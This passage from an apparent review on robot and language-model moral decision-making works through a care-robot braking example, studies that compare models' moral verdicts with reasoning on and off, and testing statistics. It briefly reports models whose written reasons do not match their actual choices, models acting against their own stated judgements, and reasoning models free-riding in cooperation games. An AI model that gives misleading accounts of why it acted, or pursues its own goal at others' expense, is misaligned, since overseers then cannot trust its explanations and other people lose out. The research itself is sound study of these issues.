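The 2019 paper describes a plan and has no results for the combined system. The plan's main difficulty is that the strength of an emotion may have little to do with which framework is right. In the same situation on the ward, empathy for the seated patient could lead the care robot to turn, while guilt about knocking someone over last week could lead it to brake. An emotion may be a good sign that something morally important is at stake without being a reliable way to decide what to do about it.

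### Gaining time with a provisional action

The robot can sometimes delay choosing between its two answers by taking a provisional action, which is a reversible, low-harm step that gives it time to deliberate. In the soup case, it could immediately start braking at 0.5 m/s², a rate assumed to be too gentle to spill the soup.

If this braking starts as soon as the person appears, then after *t* seconds the robot's speed is 1.5 − 0.5*t* and its distance from the person is 2 − 1.5*t* + 0.25*t*². Hard braking still works as long as this distance is at least the stopping distance:

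2 − 1.5*t* + 0.25*t*² ≥ (1.5 − 0.5*t*)²/4

The two sides are equal at about 1.85 s, compared with 0.96 s without the provisional action. These figures exclude the 0.15 s delay in the sensors and motors. With the delay, the deadlines for the robot's choices change as follows.

| Choice | Deadline at constant speed | Deadline with provisional braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at 2 m/s² | 0.81 s | 1.41 s |
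| Brake gently at 1 m/s² | 0.43 s | 1.05 s |
| Turn at least 1 m from the person | 0.52 s | 0.57 s |

The extra time is most useful for gentle braking. A planner that takes 0.6 s can now recommend gentle braking while it is still possible, which may spare both people and remove the conflict between hard braking and turning. The deadline for turning moves by only 0.05 s, because the robot keeps getting closer while it waits. A provisional action can therefore favour some answers over others. If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the deadline for hard braking moves only from 0.38 s to 0.55 s.

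Provisional braking can't replace the final decision, because the robot will hit the person at about 0.7 m/s if it never brakes any harder. The meta-controller therefore needs a fallback at the new deadline, which here would be hard braking.

Sometimes no provisional action exists. If the person steps out 0.7 m ahead, even immediate hard braking ends in a collision at about 0.6 m/s, and braking gently at first would make it worse. There is also no provisional action when waiting is itself harmful, as when a patient has stopped breathing, or when stopping halfway is dangerous, as when the robot is helping someone out of a chair. In Scheutz and Malle's example, however, the robot can help the patient into a more comfortable position while it tries to reach the supervisor. It had offered to do this before the patient asked for a painkiller.

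A robot can also act before any conflict arises. Kuipers (2016), in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, argues that asking how a self-driving car should choose between a pedestrian and its passengers is the wrong question. In a narrow street with blocked views, the car should already have been driving slowly and keeping its distance from places where someone might step out. Driving this way also shows other people that the car takes the risk seriously. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), adds that a car should signal to drivers behind it that it is about to slow down.

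The soup case supports Kuipers's argument. At 1.3 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, the robot could stop within 1.9 m while braking gently enough not to spill the soup, if it started braking immediately. At 1 m/s it could deliberate for 0.85 s first. A 30 m trip through the ward would then take 30 s instead of 20 s, which seems a reasonable delay when the robot is carrying something hot. Kuipers accepts that careful driving can't prevent every such emergency, so the designer still needs a rule for the rest.

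### When the disagreement comes too late

The planner will often finish after the robot has acted. Suppose it returns a result at 0.9 s showing that the robot should have turned, when the robot is already braking hard. That result is too late to help this patient but may be useful for later ones.

Kuipers's design works on three time-scales. As in Haidt's model, a fast response comes first and slower reasoning mostly justifies it. Over a much longer time, people and robots influence each other's judgements through examples and explanations. Kuipers cites the abolition of slavery, in which societies revised a moral belief that had lasted for millennia. Conclusions reached this way can eventually become new fast rules.

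Leaving revision mostly to others would be a poor choice for a care robot. A planner built mainly to justify the reflex will produce reasons why braking was right, and the engineers may never learn that the planner found a better option. The designer can instead have the planner evaluate the options without access to the robot's choice. If the robot must also explain its actions to a nurse, a separate program can write the explanation from the stored record.

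For this to work, the robot has to save the record before anyone starts explaining. Sun describes a memory in CLARION that could serve as a model. For each time step, it stores what the agent perceived, did and thought, the reward it received, what it perceived next and the time. Scheutz and Malle also have the robot store when and where it generated alternatives and proposed overrides. An entry for the soup case might look like this.

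| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | 1.5 m/s, person 2 m ahead, carrying soup, patient 0.6 m from the tray |
| Fast answer | Brake hard, ready at 0.02 s |
| Deliberate answer | Turn, ready at 0.90 s, expected harm 0.8 against 3 |
| Options not evaluated | Brake gently |
| Conflict rule | Use the fast answer at the deadline |
| Action | Braked hard from 0.81 s |
| Result | Soup spilled, nobody burned |

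The late answer is the most important item to record, and the easiest to lose if the robot stops its planner at the deadline and deletes the unfinished work. The robot should also record encounters in which the two processes agreed. Without those records, nobody can tell how often the processes disagree or whether the disagreements have something in common.

### When to change a reflex

One disagreement is a poor reason to change a reflex, because the planner may be wrong. Suppose that nurses and engineers review 20 cases in which the robot braked hard but the planner's answer was to turn. Turning does less harm on average only if the planner is right more than 69% of the time, as calculated above. If the reviewers side with the planner in 14 cases, or 70%, that is weak evidence for changing the reflex. They would side with a planner exactly at the break-even point in 18 or more cases only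 about 3% of the time, so 18 would be good evidence that the reflex needs changing.

The reviewers should see the situation but not the result. If they know that a patient got burned, they may conclude that braking was wrong even if it was the better choice given what the robot could detect.

If the reflex needs changing, the engineers should usually narrow the condition that triggers it and keep the response the same. Hard braking is still right when the robot is carrying linen, so they could add an exception for hot liquid near a patient. They must test the exception against old cases in which the reflex worked, including those where the person ahead was walking towards the robot. An exception that makes the robot turn more often needs stronger evidence than one that makes it slow down earlier, because turning exposes the frail person to a new risk.

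CLARION's explicit rules can change at once, while its neural networks learn gradually, partly from those rules. The engineers could similarly add the soup exception as an explicit rule on the day they approve it and retrain the fast network later. The rule has to run as fast as a reflex, or the robot will brake before the rule can take effect.

People pass on moral changes through years of argument and example, but a hospital can copy a new reflex to all its robots overnight. A mistaken reflex spreads just as quickly, so it is safer to try any new reflex on one robot first and keep the old one in case it needs to be restored.

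## What deliberation changes in language models

Language models offer some evidence on whether deliberation improves moral answers, because many can answer a question either immediately or after a reasoning step in which they write intermediate text. Researchers can give the same model the same dilemma in both modes and compare its answers, whereas most of the time-pressure experiments on people had to compare one group with another.

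### Five models with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made this comparison with five models and 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, questions of loyalty and fairness, and current dilemmas such as pandemic triage. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode, which produced 2,963 usable answers out of 3,000. Each answer had to contain a yes-or-no verdict, brief reasons, and one of six labels for the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological. The table compares each model's majority answers in the two modes.

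| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Frameworks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

All five models changed the framework they named more often than the verdict. This doesn't show that reasoning mostly changes the justification, as Haidt claims about people, because the models also varied when the setting stayed the same. Across three identical calls, a model's verdict differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its framework on 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three answers removes some of this noise, but without a second run in the same mode for comparison, we can't tell how many of the changes in the table come from reasoning. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*,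 found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers.

Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and split on the other 21, including versions of the footbridge case and the torture of a suspect to find a bomb. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

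Madur made about 20 comparisons, so at least one was likely to pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides that threshold by 20, to 0.0025. This result (*p* = 0.026) passes the usual threshold, but its *p*-value is about ten times the corrected one.

The choice of scenarios also makes a rise in agreement more likely. Madur picked the 21 because the models disagreed about them without reasoning, and anything selected for an extreme result tends to look less extreme when measured again. Among the other 79 scenarios, where the models had been unanimous, reasoning led to disagreement in four. Over all 100, the proportion of agreeing pairs rises only from about 90.3% to 91.5%.

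Reasoning may also make models more even-handed. Ten cases each came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three cases without reasoning, but in only one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two such cases to one, while Claude and Gemini each stayed at one. Madur recommends reasoning as a sensible default where fairness matters, but the total fell by only four cases across the five models.

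Madur, working alone, wrote the scenarios, and no independent panel validated them or supplied correct answers. The classic dilemmas probably also appear often in the models' training data. The amount of reasoning differed by a factor of 80, so the table can't show that reasoning changes Qwen's answers more readily than Claude's, because Qwen may just have reasoned for longer. For Gemini, even the "instant" setting allowed a little reasoning.

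### Higher ratings, same decision

Nobody seems to have repeated Madur's comparison exactly, but other researchers have switched reasoning on and off in different moral tasks. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested seven models in both modes on cases where two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for instance by heavy drinking. Five of the models rated that patient as more responsible with reasoning on. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash, the average increase was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

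The decision about the kidney hardly changed between modes. In both, the models overwhelmingly left it to chance, whereas 67.6% of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health. Hosseini and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. When the models rated the other patient highly responsible but still chose a lottery, they had usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

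The ratings suggest that reasoning makes models judge more like people, but the allocations do not support this. It is also unclear whether the models should move towards the human answer, since ethicists disagree about whether a patient's past behaviour should count at all.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studied how 22 models respond when a dilemma gains a morally relevant detail, such as a stranger becoming a family member. These details typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. The main experiment ran with reasoning off, and a check with reasoning on showed only marginal differences.

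### Is it the moral reasoning or just the extra text?

A model that reasons before it answers also writes more, so a fair test of deliberation needs a control condition in which the model writes as much about something else. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a pre-registered study of small open models, included this control.

In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average wait in the emergency room. The true figure is 38 minutes, but reporting less than 30 would earn a bonus that saves three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct picked the honest entry when asked which was right, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when it had to act as Dana and reply with a single letter. Across the scenarios where the model was most prone to this, it chose the option it had judged wrong about one time in five.

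Reblitz-Richardson then gave the models up to 512 tokens before they acted, either to think about what was at stake or to restate the situation without evaluating it. Compared with restating, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 and by 35 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two figures aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 seldom finished reasoning within the limit. In OLMo-3, adding a sentence that named the relevant norm to the restatement produced about a third of the effect of moral reasoning. A designer could therefore get part of the benefit from a reminder, with almost no delay.

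Pressure clearly widened the gap between judging and acting only in these two models. Tulu 3 showed no such gap, nor did GPT-OSS-20B, which was tested without its reasoning, and the evidence on Qwen2.5 was unclear. A slow process has less to correct in a model that already acts on its judgements.

In most of these scenarios, the option that follows the rule also harms fewer people. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 264 more scenarios with the help of two language models. In these, following a written approval procedure lets an absent third party suffer a loss, and openly departing from it prevents the loss. The agent can also contact the approver, but the reply would come too late.

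GPT-OSS-20B chose the protective departure from the rule in 140 of 258 cases when it answered immediately, but in only 65 after reasoning. It switched directly between departing from the rule and following it in 44 cases, and in 42 of those it switched to following the rule. OLMo-3 also moved towards following the rule, while Llama-3.1 moved mainly towards contacting the approver. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human to review a sample of the cases, would have departed from the rule in nine out of ten.

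This resembles the study in which reflection made people more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If the care robot's planner behaved like GPT-OSS-20B, more thought would make it more likely to withhold the painkiller when a patient is in pain and the robot can't reach its supervisor. The experiment covers one kind of rule and three fairly small models, but it is a good reason to test a planner on cases where following the usual rule does harm.

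### A study with the opposite result

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that reasoning often makes a model's advice match its stated values less closely. They first asked each model which of ten values, such as security or benevolence, its advice should encourage in a given situation. The model then advised the user, either immediately or after four written reasoning steps. Another language model scored how well the advice matched the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would score about 0.3. The table gives the scores on 500 situations.

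| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct closer to its own judgement in Reblitz-Richardson's study but further from its stated values in Rakshit and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the measurement. Rakshit and colleagues count silence about a value as neutrality, so advice that concentrates on the most important value and drops the minor ones could score lower without being worse. They also had no control of the same length. For a robot that has to choose among a few fixed actions, Reblitz-Richardson's test is more relevant. Rakshit and colleagues also found that checking and rewriting the finished advice improved its match with the model's stated values more than correcting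 the reasoning behind it, which is useful if the robot also talks to patients.

### Do the reasons produce the verdict?

A planner's written reasoning would help someone judge the robot if it showed how the robot decided. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), this requires that the steps be causally relevant and that the conclusion depend on them. Suppose the care robot's planner writes that it chose to turn because of the soup. If an engineer deletes the soup from the reasoning and the planner still chooses to turn, the soup was probably not the reason.

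*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model settled on it before starting to write, and cites evidence that this happens in some general reasoning tasks. Madur's models kept 91 to 99% of their verdicts when reasoning was on, so those verdicts may also have been pre-committed. Researchers often treat an unchanged answer as a sign of after-the-fact reasoning, but a model can also reach the answer it would have given anyway through genuine reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stay the same mostly on questions where the model already leans strongly one way, whereas reasoning that misrepresents the model's decision is more common where it leans weakly.

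In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas. They had language models grade the explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% among people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the stage.

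In most models, the chosen action roughly fitted the stated reasons. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices that suited a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. A mismatch suggests that the stated reasons didn't produce the choice, but a match doesn't show that they did, because a model can write suitable reasons for a choice it has already made. Reblitz-Richardson's control gives better evidence, because what the model wrote about changed what it did, though it doesn't show which of the written reasons mattered.

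People do not reliably catch errors in a model's moral reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into such reasoning and had people read it. The readers' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they noticed an error, and they missed omissions more often than contradictions. A nurse who thinks the robot was right to brake may therefore not notice that its explanation leaves out the soup.

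### Telling a model how to reason

How a model is told to reason can matter as much as whether it reasons. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models, with 3 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of moral questions with labelled answers. Compared with asking for only an answer, asking for reasons first raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A prompt that combined a list of basic human values with care ethics, which stresses empathy and relationships, raised it by 3.7 points. The best prompt told the model to derive its answer from first principles and raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

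These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Chakraborty and colleagues chose the two structured prompts after testing many on two of the same models and the same four datasets. Accuracy here also means agreement with the people who labelled the answers. Still, this is the clearest sign that a slow process can improve moral answers by some outside standard. Chakraborty and colleagues also made a small model more accurate by training it on the reasoning of larger ones, but it still writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it would not serve as the care robot's fast process.

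Models may also be able to identify more morally relevant considerations than they include in their ordinary answers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested three leading models on 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should consider. The models' ordinary answers covered 68 to 72% of this material. When asked to write a marking scheme instead, the models covered 84 to 89%. An automated judge compared the models' responses with the philosophers' schemes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

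This suggests a use for language models before the robot enters the ward. LIDA can object to a plan only if someone has designed a codelet to detect the problem. A language model could list many things that might matter when a robot carries food past patients, and engineers could check whether the robot has a detector for each.

### Biases in the slow answer

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in the dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the others, where a moral rule conflicted with costs and benefits, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. A second, pre-registered study with 490 people found this omission bias again.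 In that study, the models other than GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" even when rewording made "no" stand for the opposite action, a tendency people didn't show.

A planner biased toward answering "no" could say "no" to both "Should the robot turn?" and "Should the robot keep going?" It is safer to have it choose from a list that includes doing nothing, and to ask several times with the options in a different order. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the biases appeared with different models and prompting methods. However, the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which came out before reasoning modes were common. The results don't show whether such a mode reduces these biases.

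### Reasoning and cooperation

More reasoning can also make a model less cooperative. In a public goods game, each player decides how many points to put into a shared pot. Suppose four players have 10 points each, and the organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in all their points, each ends up with 20. A player who puts in nothing while the others put in everything gets 25. If all four work this out and keep their points, each has only 10.

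*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models without explicit reasoning, such as GPT-4o, with reasoning models, such as o1, in six games of cooperation and punishment. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Similarly, people who decided faster in one such game were more likely to cooperate.

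GPT-4o and o1 were trained differently, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than Madur's. Both models are also old now. But the mechanism is plausible, because reasoning helps a system pursue whatever goal it has. If several care robots share one lift, and each planner's goal is to deliver its own meals on time, better planning could lead every robot to hold the lift for its next trip.

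### How much a designer can infer

For a yes-or-no decision, a simple calculation shows what is missing from these comparisons. If reasoning changes a fraction *f* of the verdicts, and a fraction *q* of the changes are corrections, the proportion of right answers rises by

*f* × *q* − *f* × (1 − *q*) = *f*(2*q* − 1)

Madur found that reasoning changed 9% of Qwen's verdicts. If 70% of those changes corrected a wrong answer (an invented *q* of 0.7) and the rest replaced a right one, reasoning would produce 3.6 more right answers per 100. With Claude's 1%, it could add at most one. If *q* is below 0.5, reasoning reduces the number of right answers. Madur measured *f*, the share of verdicts that changed, but had no correct answers from which to work out *q*. Agreement between models can't replace correct answers, because five models can agree on the wrong one. This problem is common. Snoswell,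 Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most tests check whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

Written dilemmas also have no physical deadline. At about 0.047 s per token, the speed in the earlier real-time experiment, Claude's 33 reasoning tokens would take 1.6 s and Qwen's 2,639 about two minutes, but the care robot has only 0.81 s. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), a test without moral content in which the situation changes while the model answers, skipping the reasoning made the typical response 0.77 s faster for a model called Terra and 1.13 s faster for one called Luna. Terra was still 81.9% accurate when time didn't count, but Luna's accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points.

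A language model that answers without a reasoning step also differs greatly from a reflex. It reads a description in which somebody has already stated that the soup is hot and a patient is sitting next to it, whereas the care robot's reflex receives only a distance and a speed. A planner that takes the soup into account could therefore improve on the reflex far more often than reasoning changed the verdicts of Madur's models. The reviews in which nurses and engineers judge disagreements between the robot's planner and reflex would show whether it does.

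## Testing whether the fast response can be trusted

Reviews of the robot's disagreements can start only once it is in use. Before that, the hospital needs evidence that the fast response works when deliberation finishes too late to correct it. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about when people should trust their quick moral judgements, and their arguments can help the hospital decide what to test.

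### Greene's argument

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene starts with how automatic responses come to work well. Dale explains in *Neurons and normativity* (2020) that Greene thinks only trial and error can shape these responses properly, and that people benefit from it in three ways. Their genes may predispose them to fear snakes, their culture teaches them to fear guns even if they have never been hurt by one, and personal experience teaches them not to touch a hot stove.

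Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have inadequate experience of it from all three sources. His first premise is that people facing such a problem should trust conscious reasoning more than their automatic responses. He adds that many important moral problems, such as climate change and global terrorism, are probably unfamiliar. His last premise is that rule-based judgements come from the automatic system and outcome-based ones from reasoning. He concludes that people should trust outcome-based judgements more when they face unfamiliar moral problems.

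The last premise is the weakest, since people's quick answers often favour the better outcome. A robot designer doesn't need it, because the first premise is already a reason not to rely on a fast response that nothing has prepared for the situation. In a care robot, the reflexes it leaves the factory with correspond to genes, what it copies from people or other robots to culture, and what it learns on the ward to personal experience. But an engineer can also calculate a braking distance from physics and store it without any trial and error, so for a robot, a careful check can partly replace experience.

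Dale objects that "unfamiliar" is too vague to apply. Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is learning to drive, yet most learners have spent years as passengers and played with toy cars, and evolution has equipped them to track moving objects. If a little relevant experience makes a problem familiar, hardly any problem is unfamiliar, but if the experience has to match exactly, nearly every problem is, because circumstances never repeat in full. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the concept.

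That is a good reason not to rest a theory of ethics on it. But a robot's history is easier to examine. Its log might contain 4,000 encounters with linen, 12 with soup, and none with soup while a patient was next to the tray. Greene's definition depends on whether experience is adequate, and the log can't show how many encounters are enough. Often the only way to find out is to see how well the response works.

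### Good data and a good trainer

*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) gives two conditions for learning a good intuition. The learner needs good data, meaning cases that represent the problems it will face later. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. The learner also needs a good trainer, one whose feedback matches the values of whoever will rely on the result, just as a fishing instructor has to know which fish are worth catching.

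Bad training can do harm even if the world never changes. In one of Greene's examples, a rat's favourite food contains a slow-building poison that the rat can't detect. Every meal feels rewarding, so the rat keeps eating until it dies. The care robot has a similar problem if its reward doesn't account for burns.

Greene also distinguishes flexibility in learning a response from flexibility in using it. A response may draw on years of varied experience and still be fixed when it is used. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may go on pressing it after eating its fill. A sophisticated training method therefore does not guarantee that the response will suit the case at hand.

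Slow thinking doesn't necessarily correct bad intuitions, because it takes intuitions as inputs. If the bad ones are stronger than the good ones, they may dominate even a long deliberation. A hospital should therefore test the fast response on its own and then test the whole system.

### Railton's defence of intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of intuition. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that the emotional system is a flexible learner that keeps revising its evaluation of a situation, rather than a set of fixed responses. His main example, as Greene retells it, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling goes against her habits, so it can't be a simple reflex, and it draws on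 long experience that she could not have put into words.

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) applies this view to the trolley cases. On Cushman's account, pushing feels wrong because people have attached a negative value to the action. Railton thinks intuitions can also come from learned models of what actions cause and what kind of person performs them. To test whether physical force explains the verdicts, he looked for cases where force and disapproval do not occur together, and asked his ethics students to vote on them anonymously.

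In his Bus case, a suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a bus. As a large man gets off, you can save five passengers by pushing him into the bomber, which kills them both. In Beckon, you can stop the trolley by beckoning a large man onto the track. In Wave, you can wave five workers off the track, but another man will misunderstand and step in front of the trolley. The students also said how their trust in a friend would change if the friend had acted.

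| Case | Involves a push | Would act | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | 85% | 18% |
| Footbridge | Yes | 41% | 78% |
| Bus | Yes | 70% | 20% |
| Beckon | No | 42% | 79% |
| Wave | No | 87% | 13% |

If a stored aversion to pushing explained these answers, answers to Bus should resemble those to the footbridge case, and answers to Beckon those to the switch case. The results were the opposite. Railton suggests that the students quickly imagined each scene and sensed that someone who could push or beckon a man to his death would be unusually callous.

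These were informal polls of 30 to 45 students, who discussed the cases and saw the results of earlier votes. Railton also acknowledges that Bus differs from the footbridge case in many ways. The polls can't establish his explanation, but they make it harder to believe that quick moral judgements respond only to the physical action.

Greene sees no fundamental disagreement with Railton. He quotes Railton's warning that if people's experience is "impoverished, unrepresentative, or biased", their responses will be too. He also cites a joint paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied expertise. They agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Greene differs from Railton in emphasis, since he thinks people trust their moral intuitions far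 too much. A hospital can test one response on one kind of ward without deciding who is right about intuitions in general.

### Why a good record is not enough

A fast response can have a good record and still be worse than something else the robot could have done. Stenseke calls this "optimistic conservatism": people keep following a rule because it has worked before, and never learn about the better outcome they would have found with more thought. Even if a robot has made a thousand hard stops without an injury, gentle braking might have been safer. The tester can compare the two using the replays that the robot runs in simulation while it recharges.

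Even when a system responds quickly, collecting enough examples and training it beforehand can both be very demanding, as Stenseke points out.

He also uses an example about weather to explain why no amount of training makes a response reliable everywhere. If each of three days can be sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences. Any fixed method of prediction makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, it is right half the time, no better than guessing. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and it happens to predict those well. Likewise, a test on one ward is evidence about another only if the wards are alike in the ways that matter, and the tester should write down those ways.

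Greene, Railton and Stenseke thus leave the tester with a practical question: has this response been trained and checked on situations like this one?

### A test procedure

The tester first defines the operating conditions. For the care robot, these might be a speed of up to 1.5 m/s, a dry and level floor, and people walking at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot also needs an instruction for when it leaves these conditions, such as to slow down and call a nurse. It can follow that instruction only if it detects the change, so a dry floor can't serve as an operating condition unless the robot can detect a wet one.

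The next step is to list hazards, using sources such as nurses and the ward's accident records. The list should cover missed detections and late responses as well as bad choices, because any of these can lead to a person being knocked down.

The tester then builds cases. Ordinary cases should occur in about the same proportions as on the ward. Railton's method is a good way to find unusual ones. He found Bus and Beckon by drawing up a grid of features and looking for cases to fill the empty cells. For the care robot, a grid of load (linen or soup) against patient (near or not) has only four cells, but one of them is soup with nobody near, the case that the copied model got wrong.

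With ten yes-or-no features, the grid has 1,024 cells, but six well-chosen cases can cover all four combinations of every pair of features. Six cases would miss many failures that take three features to produce, such as soup, a nearby patient and no lid, so the combinations that worry the nurses need their own cases. Some pairs of cases should differ only in something that ought not to matter, such as the colour of the curtains or the age of the seated patient.

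If the people who supplied the training judgements also judge the robot's answers, the robot will pass wherever it has copied their blind spots, which is Greene's problem of the bad trainer. The judges should therefore be different people, including patients, and each should decide what the robot ought to do before seeing what it did. When they split six to four, it makes little sense to count either answer as an error. The testers should still record such cases, because a robot that always resolves them against the seated patient has a bias that the hospital should know about.

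Testers should report errors separately by type of case and by severity, because a single average can hide a fast response that nearly always fails in one kind of situation.

The robot has to take the test under its real deadline, on its own computer, while it does its other usual work. The clock should start when the person comes into view and stop when the motors respond, and a correct answer that comes too late counts as an error. Average times are misleading here. If 99 responses take 0.3 s and one takes 1.5 s, the average is 0.31 s, but the robot misses its deadline once in 100 encounters, or once every five days at 20 encounters a day.

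After every change, the tester has to retest at least the types of case that the change could affect. A taller soup bowl or a move to another ward may matter as much as new software. Some of the cases should be new each time, because if engineers correct a mistake and rerun the same case, a pass shows only that they have fixed that case.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the hospital wants the fast response to fail less than once in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives

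*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For *p* = 1/10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One robot with 20 encounters a day would take more than four years to complete them. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

Simulation is much faster, but the trials have to be independent. If a tester runs each of 300 scenes 100 times with small changes in distance, the 30,000 runs are far from 30,000 independent trials. A mistake in how the simulator models soup would also affect every run.

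The guarantee covers only the mixture of cases in the test. If 5% of the 30,000 trials are unusual, a perfect score on those 1,500 supports a failure rate below 1 in 500. If soup with an empty corridor comes up once in 1,000 trials, the tester has just 30 examples, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, even though the bound for the whole test is 1 in 10,000.

The tester can get round this by including far more unusual cases than the ward produces and then weighting the results by how common each type is. Testing more unusual cases gives a more precise estimate of how well the robot handles them. If it gets 14 of 20 right, its true success rate on such cases could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it gets 350 of 500 right, the range narrows to about 66% to 74%.

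### When most errors come from a few cases

Suppose such a test shows that the fast response is right in 98% of all encounters but in only 70% of unusual cases, which make up 5% of the total. In 10,000 encounters, it then makes 200 errors, and 150 of them, or three quarters, come from the 500 unusual cases.

The designer adds a detector that sends 80% of unusual cases to a deliberator, along with 5% of ordinary ones by mistake. The deliberator is right 95% of the time and, for now, always finishes before the deadline.

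| Type of encounter | Number | Errors by the fast response alone | Errors with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, sent to the deliberator | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| Unusual, not sent | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary, sent to the deliberator | 475 | 2.5 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary, not sent | 9,025 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 121.3 |

The error rate falls from 2.0% to 1.2%, and the robot deliberates in 8.75% of encounters. The deliberator is less accurate overall than the fast response, and would make 500 errors if it handled every encounter. It helps because it mostly receives the cases that the fast response handles badly.

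The ordinary cases that the detector sends over have about 24 errors instead of 2 or 3. The people in those encounters would have been safer without the detector. If it sent over more than about 24% of ordinary cases, the extra errors would outweigh its benefit. Testers should therefore measure false alarms as carefully as missed cases.

The calculation also assumes that the unusual cases the detector misses are no harder than those it catches. They could well be harder, since if the detector classifies an unusual situation as ordinary, the fast response may do the same. In the worst case, the fast response gets all 100 missed cases wrong, which brings the total with the detector to 191 errors and removes nearly all the improvement.

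Deadlines also reduce the benefit. If half the deliberations in each group run out of time and the fast answer stands, the total is about 161 errors. A test that lets the deliberator finish every time would overstate how much deliberation helps.

### MoralityGym

In 2023, Stenseke wrote that machine ethics had no benchmarks for comparing systems. *MoralityGym* now provides one, with 98 variations on the trolley problem in a simple grid world. At each step, the agent can move, stay put, pull a lever or push someone. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step. The benchmark records moral violations separately, so an agent can complete its task perfectly and still score badly on morality.

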